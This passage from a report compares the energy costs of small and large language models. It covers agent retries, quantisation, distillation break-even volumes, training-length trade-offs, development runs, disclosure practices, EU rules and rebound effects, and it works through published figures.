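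They also measured retries directly by forcing some attempts to time out. On reasoning goals, each failed attempt added 0.91 to 1.08 times the energy of a goal achieved on the first try, which agrees with Siraj and Barbati's assumption. Pham's coding agent used twice as much on failures, probably because nothing cut its failing runs short at a similar point. Energy per call hardly changed in the timeout experiment, so reporting energy per call would have hidden the energy used by retries.

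Some goals don't need an agent. On 50 school mathematics problems, Qwen3 30B solved 48 with a single call and 45 as an agent, and the agent used 4.8 times as much energy per success. In one typical case, the single call produced 130 tokens and used 142 joules, while the agent produced 778 tokens and used 853 joules to reach the same answer. Agents used more energy per success in 41 of 45 comparisons, by factors of 1.8 to 51.

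The other four comparisons involved an exact calculation that models rarely got right in text. The agent passed this calculation to a calculator, and with Mistral 7B the agent used 4 percent as much energy per success as the single call. Choosing between an agent and a single call can therefore affect energy use more than choosing a smaller model.

### Small models as coding agents

Very small models have done badly at fixing bugs in large programs, which is one of the most demanding uses of agents. *SWEnergy* (2025) tested Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B in four coding agents. One agent solved 4 percent of the problems and the other three solved none, so the study calls the energy "largely wasted". Energy per completed task is undefined for those three agents because they completed no tasks.

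Newer and larger models do much better. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) tested three "lightweight" coding models with 24 to 80 billion parameters that each run on a single GPU. They combined each model with each of six harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and decides when to stop. The best of the 18 combinations, Qwen3-Coder-Next with the OpenHands harness, solved 63 of 100 problems. GPT-5, a larger model from 2025, had solved 70 of the same problems with OpenHands.

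The smaller models processed far more text per solved problem. With failed runs included, Qwen3-Coder-Next with OpenHands used 15.6 million tokens per solved problem, compared with an estimated 1.0 million for GPT-5. Of the 18 combinations, 13 used more tokens per solved problem than both GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the other large model in the comparison.

More tokens don't necessarily mean more energy. Qwen3-Coder-Next activates only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, so it could still use less energy per solved problem than GPT-5 if each of its tokens took less than a sixteenth as much energy. Outsiders can't measure that ratio. Also, most of an agent's tokens are earlier text sent again with every call, and the server can reuse much of the computation for that text from its cache.

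The harness also had a large effect. With SWE-agent in place of OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved only 22 problems and needed 87.8 million tokens for each. In nearly all of its failures, it got stuck in a loop or ran out of budget. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive versions of one harness with the same model. Later versions used nearly twice as many tokens without solving significantly more problems. Testing each model with a single harness may therefore make a poor match between the two look like a property of the model.

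### The same model with fewer bits

Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the same models. Their comparison tests precision, not parameter count, so it can't show whether a smaller model saves energy, but it does show in detail how an energy saving per token can disappear over a whole task.

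They split energy per completed task into three factors:

energy per completed task = energy per token × tokens per completed task × (energy of the whole task / energy of the model calls)

The equation is true by definition because the model-call energy and the token count cancel when the factors are multiplied. Tokens per completed task include those from failed attempts. The last factor covers the energy used while tools run and while the machine waits between calls.

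Abkin and colleagues ran two models, with 30 and 24 billion parameters, on 29 tasks ranging from database queries to bug fixes. The 4-bit versions used 6 to 16 percent less energy per token on average. Using only about 6 to 19 percent more tokens per completed task would cancel that saving.

On one query that summarised a million sales records, both versions of the Qwen model succeeded in all ten attempts. The 4-bit version used 14 percent less energy per token but wrote 59 percent more tokens, and its last factor was 6 percent lower, so it used 29 percent more energy per completed task (0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 ≈ 1.29). In six of its ten attempts, it submitted a correct answer without a closing brace and had to submit again.

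On a smaller version of the same database, the 4-bit model used 3.5 times as much energy per completed task, the worst case in the study. It took eight turns per attempt instead of three.

In each of the three main experiments, 4-bit precision clearly used more energy per completed task on only three tasks, by a median of 66 percent across the experiments. When the researchers identified such tasks in half of the runs and measured them again in the other half, the median increase for the Qwen model fell to between 31 and 45 percent. Averaged over all the tasks, 4-bit used 17 percent more energy in one experiment and 8 percent less in the other two. With a larger limit on turns and text, the 4-bit Qwen model completed 45 bug fixes, compared with 26 for the 8-bit version.

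The identity also applies to models of different sizes, where the margin is usually wider. A model that uses a tenth of the energy per token can write almost ten times as many tokens per completed task and still use less energy, if the last factor is the same for both. A few malformed tool calls can cancel the saving from quantisation, but they would hardly affect a tenfold gap. A small model is more likely to lose that advantage by failing whole tasks.

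### Short steps with checks

Supporters of small models can answer that nobody should give these models a 100-step task and check only the result. Siraj and Barbati themselves suggest dividing long tasks into short parts and checking each one. An error then means redoing one part instead of the whole task.

In their example, the small model uses 16,900 units of energy per completed task of 100 steps, about six times the large model's 2,730. Suppose the agent does the task in ten parts of ten steps and repeats a part only when a check finds a mistake. If the checks are perfect and use no energy, the total becomes 100 × e / ρ^10, which is 167 units for the small model, less than a sixth of the large model's 1,106. Even if each check used as much energy as a step of the large model, the small model's total would only double, to 334.

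Zhao and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for this approach. One of their harnesses, Agentless, takes the model through fixed stages to locate the fault and then repair it, instead of letting the model decide what to do next. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 39 problems with Agentless and 63 with OpenHands, but it used about 0.1 million tokens per solved problem with Agentless, compared with 15.6 million with OpenHands. The researchers had switched off Agentless's own tests of its repairs, so this shows the effect of a fixed structure without the checks.

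Retrying a part works only if the small model can sometimes get it right. An agent can instead give a larger model the parts that the small model fails, as in Sharma and Mehta's design. In the example, the small model fails 40 percent of the ten-step parts. If the large model takes over after one failure, each part uses an average of 54 units, about half of the 111 that the large model would use alone. This saves less than letting the small model retry, but it also works for parts that are too hard for the small model.

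Both methods depend on the quality of the checks. If each check missed one mistaken part in ten, about 48 percent of the small model's finished 100-step tasks would contain an undetected error, compared with 10 percent of the large model's. Whether a customer deserves a refund is hard to check automatically, and an agent that has already sent the money can't simply try again. For such tasks, Siraj and Barbati recommend that a person confirm each irreversible step. If a task must have a 90 percent chance of succeeding on the first attempt, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right can handle only ten steps, and one that gets 95 percent right can handle only two.

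## Whether the cost of producing a small model is counted

Energy per answer and energy per completed task both leave out the energy used to make the model, which can be a lot for a small model. Some small models learn from a large one, which someone has to train and run first, and some train on far more text than used to be normal for their size.

Meta trained its Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on up to 9 trillion tokens, using Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as teachers, according to NVIDIA, which distributes the models. Meta's model card, in the copy NVIDIA hosts, lists 916,000 GPU hours in total. Training the two small models took 830,000, and the other 86,000 presumably went on running the teachers, which has its own column in Meta's table. Meta puts the emissions at 240 tons, but training the two small models accounts for all of that (107 and 133 tons), so the total seems to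 leave out running the teachers. It also leaves out the emissions from training the teachers, which were 420 tons for Llama 3.1 8B alone, according to figures collected in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025).

### A 2,000-fold saving

Counting only part of the computation can make distillation seem to need almost none. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, calculate that making a distilled model with 8 billion parameters takes over 2,000 times less computation than training its ordinary counterpart, Qwen3-8B, which took 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. For the distilled model, they count 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations to generate about 600 million tokens of examples with a DeepSeek teacher, and 2.9 × 10¹⁹ to train the student on them.

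However, the student is a Qwen3-8B model with further training. Starting from scratch would take the 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations first, and distillation would add about 0.05 percent. The figures also omit the teacher's training. They show that improving an already trained model takes little computation, not that making one takes 2,000 times less. Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which sells the hardware that companies run such models on.

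### Distillation measured stage by stage

In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) included the teacher's work when they measured distillation. The students were OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They trained each student in three ways on a single H100.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns from the answers that come with the dataset. In logit distillation, the teacher processes the dataset, the researchers store its scores (logits) for the 100 most likely candidates at each token, and the student then learns to match those scores. In the third method, the teacher writes new answers to the dataset's prompts and the student learns from those.

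Lambert and Luccioni measured the GPU's power every half second, estimated the CPU's energy with CodeCarbon, and logged each stage separately. They repeated the runs two or three times and averaged the energy over datasets of instructions, mathematics and programming. They scored each student model's quality as the average fraction of its teacher's score that it reached on five tests.

| Student | Ordinary: kWh | Ordinary: quality | Logits: kWh | Logits: quality | Teacher's answers: kWh | Teacher's answers: quality |
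|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.0 | 0.69 | 16.9 | 0.70 | 16.7 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 19.5 | 0.90 | 28.4 | 0.78 | 28.3 | 0.79 |
| 13B | 34.6 | 0.99 | 42.5 | 0.82 | 40.7 | 0.85 |

At 1 billion parameters, logit distillation used 2.4 times as much energy as ordinary fine-tuning and raised quality by 0.01. The whole gain came from one conversation test, where the score rose from 5.5 to 6.2. On the other four tests, the distilled model matched the fine-tuned one or scored a point lower. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning used less energy and produced better models. The distilled 7-billion-parameter models did slightly better at school mathematics but fell from 69 to 55 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

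Running the teacher took about 11 kWh whatever the student's size. When students were trained on the teacher's logits, that was 65 percent of the total energy for the smallest student and 26 percent for the largest. Training the distilled students themselves took slightly less energy (5.2 kWh instead of 6.3 at 1 billion parameters) because they stopped improving sooner.

The comparison understates the energy used for ordinary fine-tuning on the mathematics and programming datasets. These datasets come from the Open-R1 project, which collected worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1, a much larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning on them is therefore also a kind of distillation, but the totals omit the energy used by the teacher, R1.

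The totals also exclude cooling, manufacturing, a short trial run, and the pretraining of both teacher and students. Pretraining is by far the largest omission. Morrison, Na and colleagues report 157,000 kWh for OLMo 2 7B, about 5,500 times the 28.4 kWh used to distill it. Leaving out pretraining is fair when choosing among the three methods, because all of them start from the same pretrained student. But the 28.4 kWh covers only adapting a 7-billion-parameter model, which is a tiny part of the energy needed to produce one.

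Developers can reuse a teacher's outputs, since they often train several students or try several settings. Lambert and Luccioni calculate how many training runs must share the outputs before distillation uses no more energy than ordinary fine-tuning:

runs needed = energy to run the teacher / (energy of ordinary training − energy of the distilled student's training)

For logit distillation at 1 billion parameters, this gives 11.0 / (6.3 − 5.2), or ten runs. It gives six runs at 7 billion and four at 13 billion, rounded up. Training one student of each size on a shared set of the teacher's answers would still use slightly more energy than ordinary fine-tuning, 61.2 kWh in total compared with 57.9 kWh.

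Training six 7B students from the same logits lowers the energy use to that of ordinary fine-tuning but does not improve the students' quality. They still score 0.78 instead of 0.90.

### How many answers repay the extra energy

The usual defence of distillation is that the small model saves energy every time someone uses it. If producing a model takes P and each answer takes e, the total after n answers is P + n × e. Setting the totals for a small model, a, and an alternative, b, equal to each other gives the break-even volume:

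n = (P_a − P_b) / (e_b − e_a)

The break-even point is the extra production energy divided by the energy saved per answer. In Lambert and Luccioni's experiment, logit distillation added 9.9 kWh at 1 billion parameters. If the distilled model replaced a larger one and saved an assumed 0.1 watt-hours per answer, it would break even after 9,900 / 0.1, or 99,000 answers. A service that gives a million answers a day would reach that number in under two and a half hours, but a researcher who needs 2,000 answers for one experiment would not reach it.

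The energy saved per request depends heavily on batching. Morrison, Na and colleagues sent 2,400 prompts to various models on an H100. When the prompts arrived at one per second, Llama 3.2 1B used about 0.07 watt-hours less per request than Llama 3.1 8B. When they all arrived at once, it used only about 0.003 watt-hours less. Offsetting 9.9 kWh would therefore take roughly 140,000 requests in the first case and 3 million in the second.

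The result also depends on what the distilled model replaces. The 1B model that Lambert and Luccioni fine-tuned in the ordinary way has the same architecture as the distilled one, so it uses the same energy per token. Replacing it with the distilled model therefore saves no energy per token, and no amount of use offsets the 9.9 kWh. They also found no distilled model that could replace a larger one at similar quality. The distilled 1B model scored 0.70, while the ordinary 7B model scored 0.90.

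### Break-even volumes in machine translation

In *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026) calculated break-even volumes for translation from English into Icelandic, Hindi and Spanish. Their teacher models had 209 million parameters and their student models 65 or 16 million, and everything ran on one V100 GPU in Finland. They counted carbon emissions instead of energy, including a share from manufacturing the GPU.

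When the models translated one sentence at a time, the students broke even with their teachers after 0.04 to 2.2 million tokens, depending on the language, the student's size and the method. Batching changed the result enormously. For Icelandic, with students that learned to match the teacher's probabilities, the volumes were:

| Student | One sentence at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million parameters | 0.44 million tokens | 285 million to 1.18 billion |
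| 65 million parameters | 1.0 million tokens | 1.09 to 3.75 billion |

The emissions from producing the students are the same in both columns. Batching cuts the emissions per token of both teacher and student, which shrinks the gap between them, so the student needs 650 to 3,700 times as many tokens as without batching to offset the emissions from its production.

The figures for single sentences come from a very wasteful way of running the models. Translating a million tokens one sentence at a time with the Icelandic teacher produced more emissions than training it on 23 million sentence pairs, so the GPU must have been nearly idle. A busy translation company would be closer to the batched figures, under which the teacher is the better choice for someone who wants a few novels translated.

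The teacher's training doesn't affect the comparison between a distilled student and its teacher, because both require it. It does count when the student is compared with a small model trained directly on human translations. That model generally had the lowest production emissions, and its running emissions equal those of a distilled student of the same size. Attieh and colleagues therefore advise developers to train it first and to consider distillation only if its translations aren't good enough.

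They also distilled Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into students with 0.6 billion, using 100,000 sentence pairs. Even without counting the emissions from training the teachers, the students had to produce 9 to 13 million tokens to break even on emissions. As in Lambert and Luccioni's experiment, most of the environmental impact came from running the teacher. For Spanish, generating translations with the 8-billion-parameter teacher emitted about 1,050 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, while training the student on them emitted 19.

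The student didn't translate as well as that teacher. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, it scored 78 to 81 for Spanish, up from 76 before distillation, while the teacher scored 86. The break-even volume is therefore for replacing the teacher with a worse translator.

### Training a small model for longer

A developer can also improve a small model without a teacher, by training it on more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study (2022) estimated how a model's error in predicting text depends on its number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D:

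predicted error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

More parameters or more training text lowers a model's error, so a smaller model can match a larger one if it is trained on enough text. For a fixed amount of training computation, the best ratio is around 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters, but this doesn't include the computation used to run the model after training.

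Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added inference. For a chosen level of error, they look for the N and D that minimise

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

where T is the number of tokens the model will process in use. The first term is training and the second is inference. As T grows, the best choice moves towards a smaller model with longer training. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use can train a 7-billion-parameter model for longer and save 17 percent of all operations.

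Llama 3 8B went much further, with 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. We can compare it with a 70-billion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla rule:

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training operations | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token in use | 16 billion | 140 billion |
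| Predicted error | 1.95 | 1.94 |

The smaller model took 1.3 × 10²³ more operations to train, but once in use it needs 124 billion fewer operations per token. Its total computation therefore falls below the larger model's after roughly a trillion tokens. Reaching that point takes 11 days at 100 billion tokens a day, a volume that Morrison, Na and colleagues say the largest providers exceed, and almost three years at a billion tokens a day.

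The predicted errors are nearly equal, but the formula probably underestimates the smaller model's error. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that quality kept improving with more text, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest. But it improved more slowly than a formula fitted to shorter runs predicts. Llama's ratio also exceeds 1,000 tokens per parameter, the point where they stopped training all but their smallest models.

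Counting operations has the opposite bias, because chips usually do arithmetic less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is being trained. Sardana and colleagues assume that training uses 50 percent of a chip's peak speed and generating text uses 1 percent. If the goal is to match the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model over 2 trillion tokens of use, a model sized by the Chinchilla rule takes 1.3 percent more operations than the best alternative but costs 36 percent more. The energy break-even for Llama 3 8B could therefore come well before a trillion tokens, particularly on a service with small batches.

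Long training can also make production emissions differ greatly between two models of the same size. Training OLMo 1B on 3 trillion tokens emitted about 10 tons, while Meta's figure for Llama 3.2 1B is 107 tons. Part of the gap comes from Meta's assumption that its chips always ran at full power.

### The runs before the final one

Few developers report the energy used by their experiments, which are the H in the 2019 cost equation. Morrison, Na and colleagues did so for a series of OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters. Before the final training runs, they ran 813 others to test settings, data mixtures and designs. These development runs used 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs used 913, so development accounted for about a third of the total.

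Development took a far larger share for the next generation, Olmo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that it used 82 percent of the GPU hours and 81 percent of the GPU energy. They put the earlier share at about 50 percent of the total, but the 2025 energy figures give a third, so the increase is larger than they suggest. Their percentages leave out 4.9 million GPU hours spent producing synthetic training data on another type of chip.

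They attribute the increase to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development accounted for 68.5 percent of the computation in pretraining, where the final run is very large, and over 91 percent in every later stage that adapts the model to instructions or reasoning.

Reasoning models need more of this later training. The final runs that turned the 32-billion-parameter base model into a reasoning model used about 98,000 kWh, 17 times as much as those for the ordinary instruction-following version. Most of that energy went to generating practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. At 7 billion parameters, the reasoning version used less than twice as much as the ordinary one, so the 17-fold difference doesn't apply to small models in general. Even at 32 billion, the reasoning stage used only about 6 percent as much energy as the final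 runs for the base model.

Financial records show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes how AI companies also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Morrison, Smith and Strubell cite its estimate that final runs took 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute spending at three companies. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, warns that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the computation may be lower than their share of the spending.

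Counting the computation used in development can change the break-even volume considerably. If development multiplied the training computation of both models in the Llama example by five, the smaller model would need about 5 trillion tokens of use to break even, instead of 1 trillion. The true multiplier for each model is unknown, and developers often run tests on small models to plan large ones, so it isn't obvious which model's total should include the energy used for those tests.

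### Dividing a teacher's energy among its uses

The same problem arises when a small model is distilled from a teacher. Attieh and colleagues describe three ways to count the energy used to train the teacher: assign all of it to the student, divide it equally among K students, or assign none because it has already been spent. This choice can affect the student's total more than the distillation itself. The final runs for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base used roughly 725,000 kWh of GPU energy. If 1,000 students shared such a teacher, each student's share would be 725 kWh, about 43 times what Lambert and Luccioni measured for the whole distillation of their 1B student.

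The choice can also determine which method looks more efficient. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, fitted a formula for the student's error, and compared distillation with ordinary training for the same total computation. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training gives a better student. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation can give a better student until ordinary training catches up, at an amount of computation that grows with the student's size.

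There is a good case for treating the energy used to train an existing teacher as already spent. Someone deciding today whether to distil Qwen3-8B can affect only the energy for running the teacher, training the student and answering requests afterwards. Counting the teacher's training as well could lead them to reject distillation even where it would save energy from now on. Dividing the training energy equally among a teacher's students is also hard in practice, because nobody knows how many students a public model will have, and each new one would reduce the share of all the earlier ones.

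This reasoning fails when a company trains a large teacher model mainly to distil it into a product. That company does decide whether to spend the energy, so it should count all of it. If every student's developer leaves out the energy used to train the teacher, that energy goes unreported unless the teacher's developer reports it. Lambert and Luccioni recommend publishing two figures, one for the student's training and one for the whole pipeline, along with the number of runs assumed to share the teacher's outputs.

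Meta used 370,000 GPU hours to train Llama 3.2 1B, according to NVIDIA's catalogue. Those hours have already been used when someone downloads the model, so any saving for that person starts with the first answer. That is a good reason to use an existing small model that does the job, but it doesn't justify a developer ignoring training hours when deciding whether to train another.

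## Whether reporting has spread and whether efficiency lowers total energy use

Any comparison of small and large models depends on published figures for their computational cost. In 2019, Schwartz and colleagues hoped that conferences would make reporting these figures normal and that researchers would then compete on efficiency. Reporting has since become more common in research papers but remains rare for the commercial models that most people use. Critics doubt that efficient models would lower AI's total energy use, since people may use more computation as it becomes cheaper.

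### Conference papers

NeurIPS now requires authors to fill in a checklist for each paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, which describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, reproduces the question on computation, where authors must say whether the paper gives enough information about computing resources for others to repeat each experiment. Under the guidelines, authors should state the type of processor, the memory, the computation for each run and an estimate of the total. They should also disclose whether the project used more computation than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments. This last disclosure covers the H in the 2019 cost equation. The checklist for ACL papers similarly covers the number of parameters, the total computational budget and the hardware.

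The NeurIPS question doesn't cover energy or emissions, and authors can answer no if they give a reason. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) answered no because the local cluster had not logged usage, and added that anyone could repeat the experiments on a modern GPU in less than 24 hours.

Nobody seems to have counted how authors answer the question, but McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, looked at what the papers contain. They had a language model read all 5,285 main-track papers from NeurIPS 2025. About 40 percent reported computational cost in some way, and about 1 percent mentioned environmental impact. In *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a similar review of a conference on AI in education, the pattern was different:

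| Conference | Papers checked | Gave computational cost (%) | Mentioned sustainability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2018 | 50 | 14 (running time only) | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5,285 | about 40 | about 1 |
| AIED 2025 | 396 | 21 | 14 |

The first row comes from *Show Your Work*, which included only experimental papers. NeurIPS also accepts purely theoretical papers, so the share among its experimental papers is probably above 40 percent. But "in some way" is a loose criterion. The rise since 2018 is probably real, but we can't tell from these figures how large it is or whether the checklist caused it.

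McGinness and colleagues chose their reviewing model by running eight models on 200 of the papers. The five strongest agreed with each other at least 90 percent of the time, so they used the smallest of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for the rest. Agreement shows that the models were consistent, though they could have made the same mistakes.

They turn this way of choosing into a general rule, the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job". A model is acceptable if its accuracy is within the combined uncertainty of the best model's:

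best accuracy − model's accuracy ≤ √(uncertainty of best² + uncertainty of model²)

The rule then selects the acceptable model with the lowest computational cost, which, despite the name, need not be the smallest.

The rule accepts more models when the test is less precise, which is a weakness. Suppose the best model scores 80 percent and a more efficient one scores 76, each with an uncertainty of 3 points. The 4-point gap is within the combined uncertainty of 4.2 points, so the more efficient model passes. A test with ten times as many questions would cut each uncertainty to 0.95 points and the combined uncertainty to 1.3, so the same model would fail.

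McGinness and colleagues also want every paper to report the carbon dioxide its experiments emitted (theirs emitted 2.49 kilograms). For closed models, they suggest assuming 50 billion active parameters, calculating the number of operations and converting that into energy. Fernandez and colleagues found that energy estimates based on operation counts were much too low, so a reporting rule that relied on this method could produce figures that look comparable but understate emissions.

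### Commercial models

Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025, drawn from Epoch AI's list. They distinguished direct disclosure, where the developer reports energy use or emissions, from indirect disclosure, where the developer releases the weights or reports the training computation so that outsiders can estimate them. Before 2019 no developer disclosed impacts directly, and 17 percent of models came with enough data for an estimate. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10 percent of that year's models, then fell sharply as more companies released commercial models without technical details. By the first quarter of 2025 most new models again had neither kind of disclosure.

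They also looked at which models people used on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84 percent of the tokens went through models with no disclosure, 14 percent through models with indirect disclosure and 2 percent through models with direct disclosure. Only one of the 20 most-used models, Llama 3.3 70B, had direct disclosure. OpenRouter doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps, so the share of all AI use without disclosure may have been higher.

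*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they reveal about their models, has similar results. Of 14 companies, nine named the provider of their computing power, but ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and DeepSeek, disclosed none of the key environmental information. Google had published its energy use per Gemini prompt a few months earlier, but that figure excludes training, and the index focuses on the impact of building models.

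### Legal duties and labels

The European Union's AI Act makes some reporting compulsory. Developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, must keep technical documentation that breaks down the model's energy consumption, according to White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*. They must also document the computation used in training. The Act's example of a measure is the number of floating-point operations, which Schwartz and colleagues proposed in 2019.

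Under the Act, developers give the documentation containing these figures to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Regulators could therefore use the figures to compare two companies' models, but customers could not. The Act exempts developers of free, open-source models from this documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The exemption covers many of the small models that people run on their own computers.

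The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, require corrections and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

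Other rules apply to whole data centres rather than individual models. Holt (2026), in *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water use*, reports that in September 2026 the EU proposed a sustainability label for data centres, to be followed by minimum performance standards. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Калифорния обязала дата-центры раскрыть энергопотребление и расход воды*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, writes that California enacted seven laws on data centres the same month, which require operators to disclose their energy and water use. A data centre's total helps people plan the local electricity grid, but it doesn't help someone choose between two models, because one data centre may run hundreds of models.

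Labels for the models themselves remain voluntary. AI Energy Score awards stars, but a company with a closed model does not have to take part. In June 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged leading AI companies to publish their environmental impact, and the UN launched a reporting initiative, according to PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI's Environmental Footprint* (2026).

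### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and colleagues argued that combining efficient model designs, specialised chips, efficient cloud data centres and locations with clean electricity could cut the energy used in training by a factor of up to 100 and emissions by a factor of up to 1,000. They expected total emissions from training to fall within the decade if the whole field adopted these practices.

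Part of their evidence was that machine learning had stayed below 15 percent of Google's energy use for three years. But Google's total energy use was growing, so machine learning's energy use would have grown even if its share had held steady.

Nobody publishes the emissions from all AI training, so we can't test the forecast directly, but emissions from the largest disclosed training runs have risen. Luccioni and colleagues list 552 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for GPT-3, from 2020, and 8,930 tons for Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, which is 16 times as much. By the 6ND rule, training the Llama model took about 120 times as many operations as training GPT-3, so total emissions rose even though emissions per operation fell to roughly an eighth.

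This comparison is rough because the GPT-3 figure is an outside estimate and the two models were trained using different electricity grids. The forecast also depended on the whole field adopting the four practices, and the decade isn't over. Still, public figures so far show no sign of a plateau.

### How rebound works

Suppose a service answers 1,000 queries a day at 1 watt-hour each, and its engineers then halve the energy per query. We would expect it to save 500 watt-hours a day, but the actual saving depends on how many queries people send afterwards:

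| Queries a day after the change | Energy used (Wh) | Energy saved (Wh) | Rebound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,400 | 700 | 300 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | −500 | 200 |

Rebound is the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels:

rebound = 1 − actual saving / expected saving

Halving the energy per query leaves a service's total energy use unchanged if queries double and raises it if they triple. Economists call such an increase backfire or the Jevons paradox. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote about coal in 1865 that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use to reduce consumption. Whether backfire is common is still disputed. According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), several reviews tend to support rebound effects,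 but some economists deny them, especially backfire, the strongest form.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford apply the idea to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). *Expert Assessment* (2025) summarises them as arguing that rebound can be direct, when people use a more efficient system more often, or indirect, when the time or money it saves goes into other things that consume resources. They expect rebound to be strong in AI because companies compete for growth and reinvest what they save.

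*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for direct rebound: an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people buy a lot more when the price falls. The first condition does not distinguish energy efficiency from cost efficiency, and the difference is important because electricity is only part of what a query costs. If electricity is a tenth of the cost, halving the energy per query lowers the price by at most 5 percent. Even if halving the price would double the number of queries, a 5 percent cut would increase queries by only about 5 percent, and the service would still save 47 percent of its energy.

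If engineers halve the chip time per query as well, the provider needs half as many chips for the same work. The price could then fall by about half, queries would double, and the energy saving would disappear. Larger batches, shorter answers and smaller models all save chip time, so they are more likely to cause rebound than better cooling is.

### Electricity use so far and projections

According to the International Energy Agency's newest detailed figures, published in April 2026 in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or a little over 1.5 percent of all electricity. That was 17 percent more than in 2024. Use by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50 percent.

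Even these figures for past years are estimates. The IEA calculates them largely from server shipments, because many operators don't publish their electricity use. For 2024 it attributes about 110 terawatt-hours to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, roughly a quarter of the total for all data centres. It had to estimate Amazon's share from data on water.

The IEA's main projection is that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity, with use by AI data centres tripling. The IEA has barely changed this projection since 2025, because shortages of chips and grid connections offset the boom in investment. Another scenario assumes more efficient models and hardware, including "rightsizing", or choosing models no larger than the task needs. Electricity use is lower in that scenario, but the IEA assumes the same demand for AI as in its main projection.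 The scenario therefore estimates what efficiency would save without any rebound, and can't be used to test whether rebound would occur.

Ordinary chat accounts for a small part of the energy data centres use. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of data centres' current use. Generating video, reasoning at length and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given task has fallen by a factor of at least ten each year.

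If that factor applied to all the work of AI data centres, a 50 percent rise in electricity use would mean 15 times as much work in a year. Major providers reported three times as many active users, so work per user would have risen fivefold. The actual figures are surely different, because these data centres also train models and much of their work has shifted to new kinds of task. But the calculation shows how electricity use can rise quickly while each task takes far less energy.

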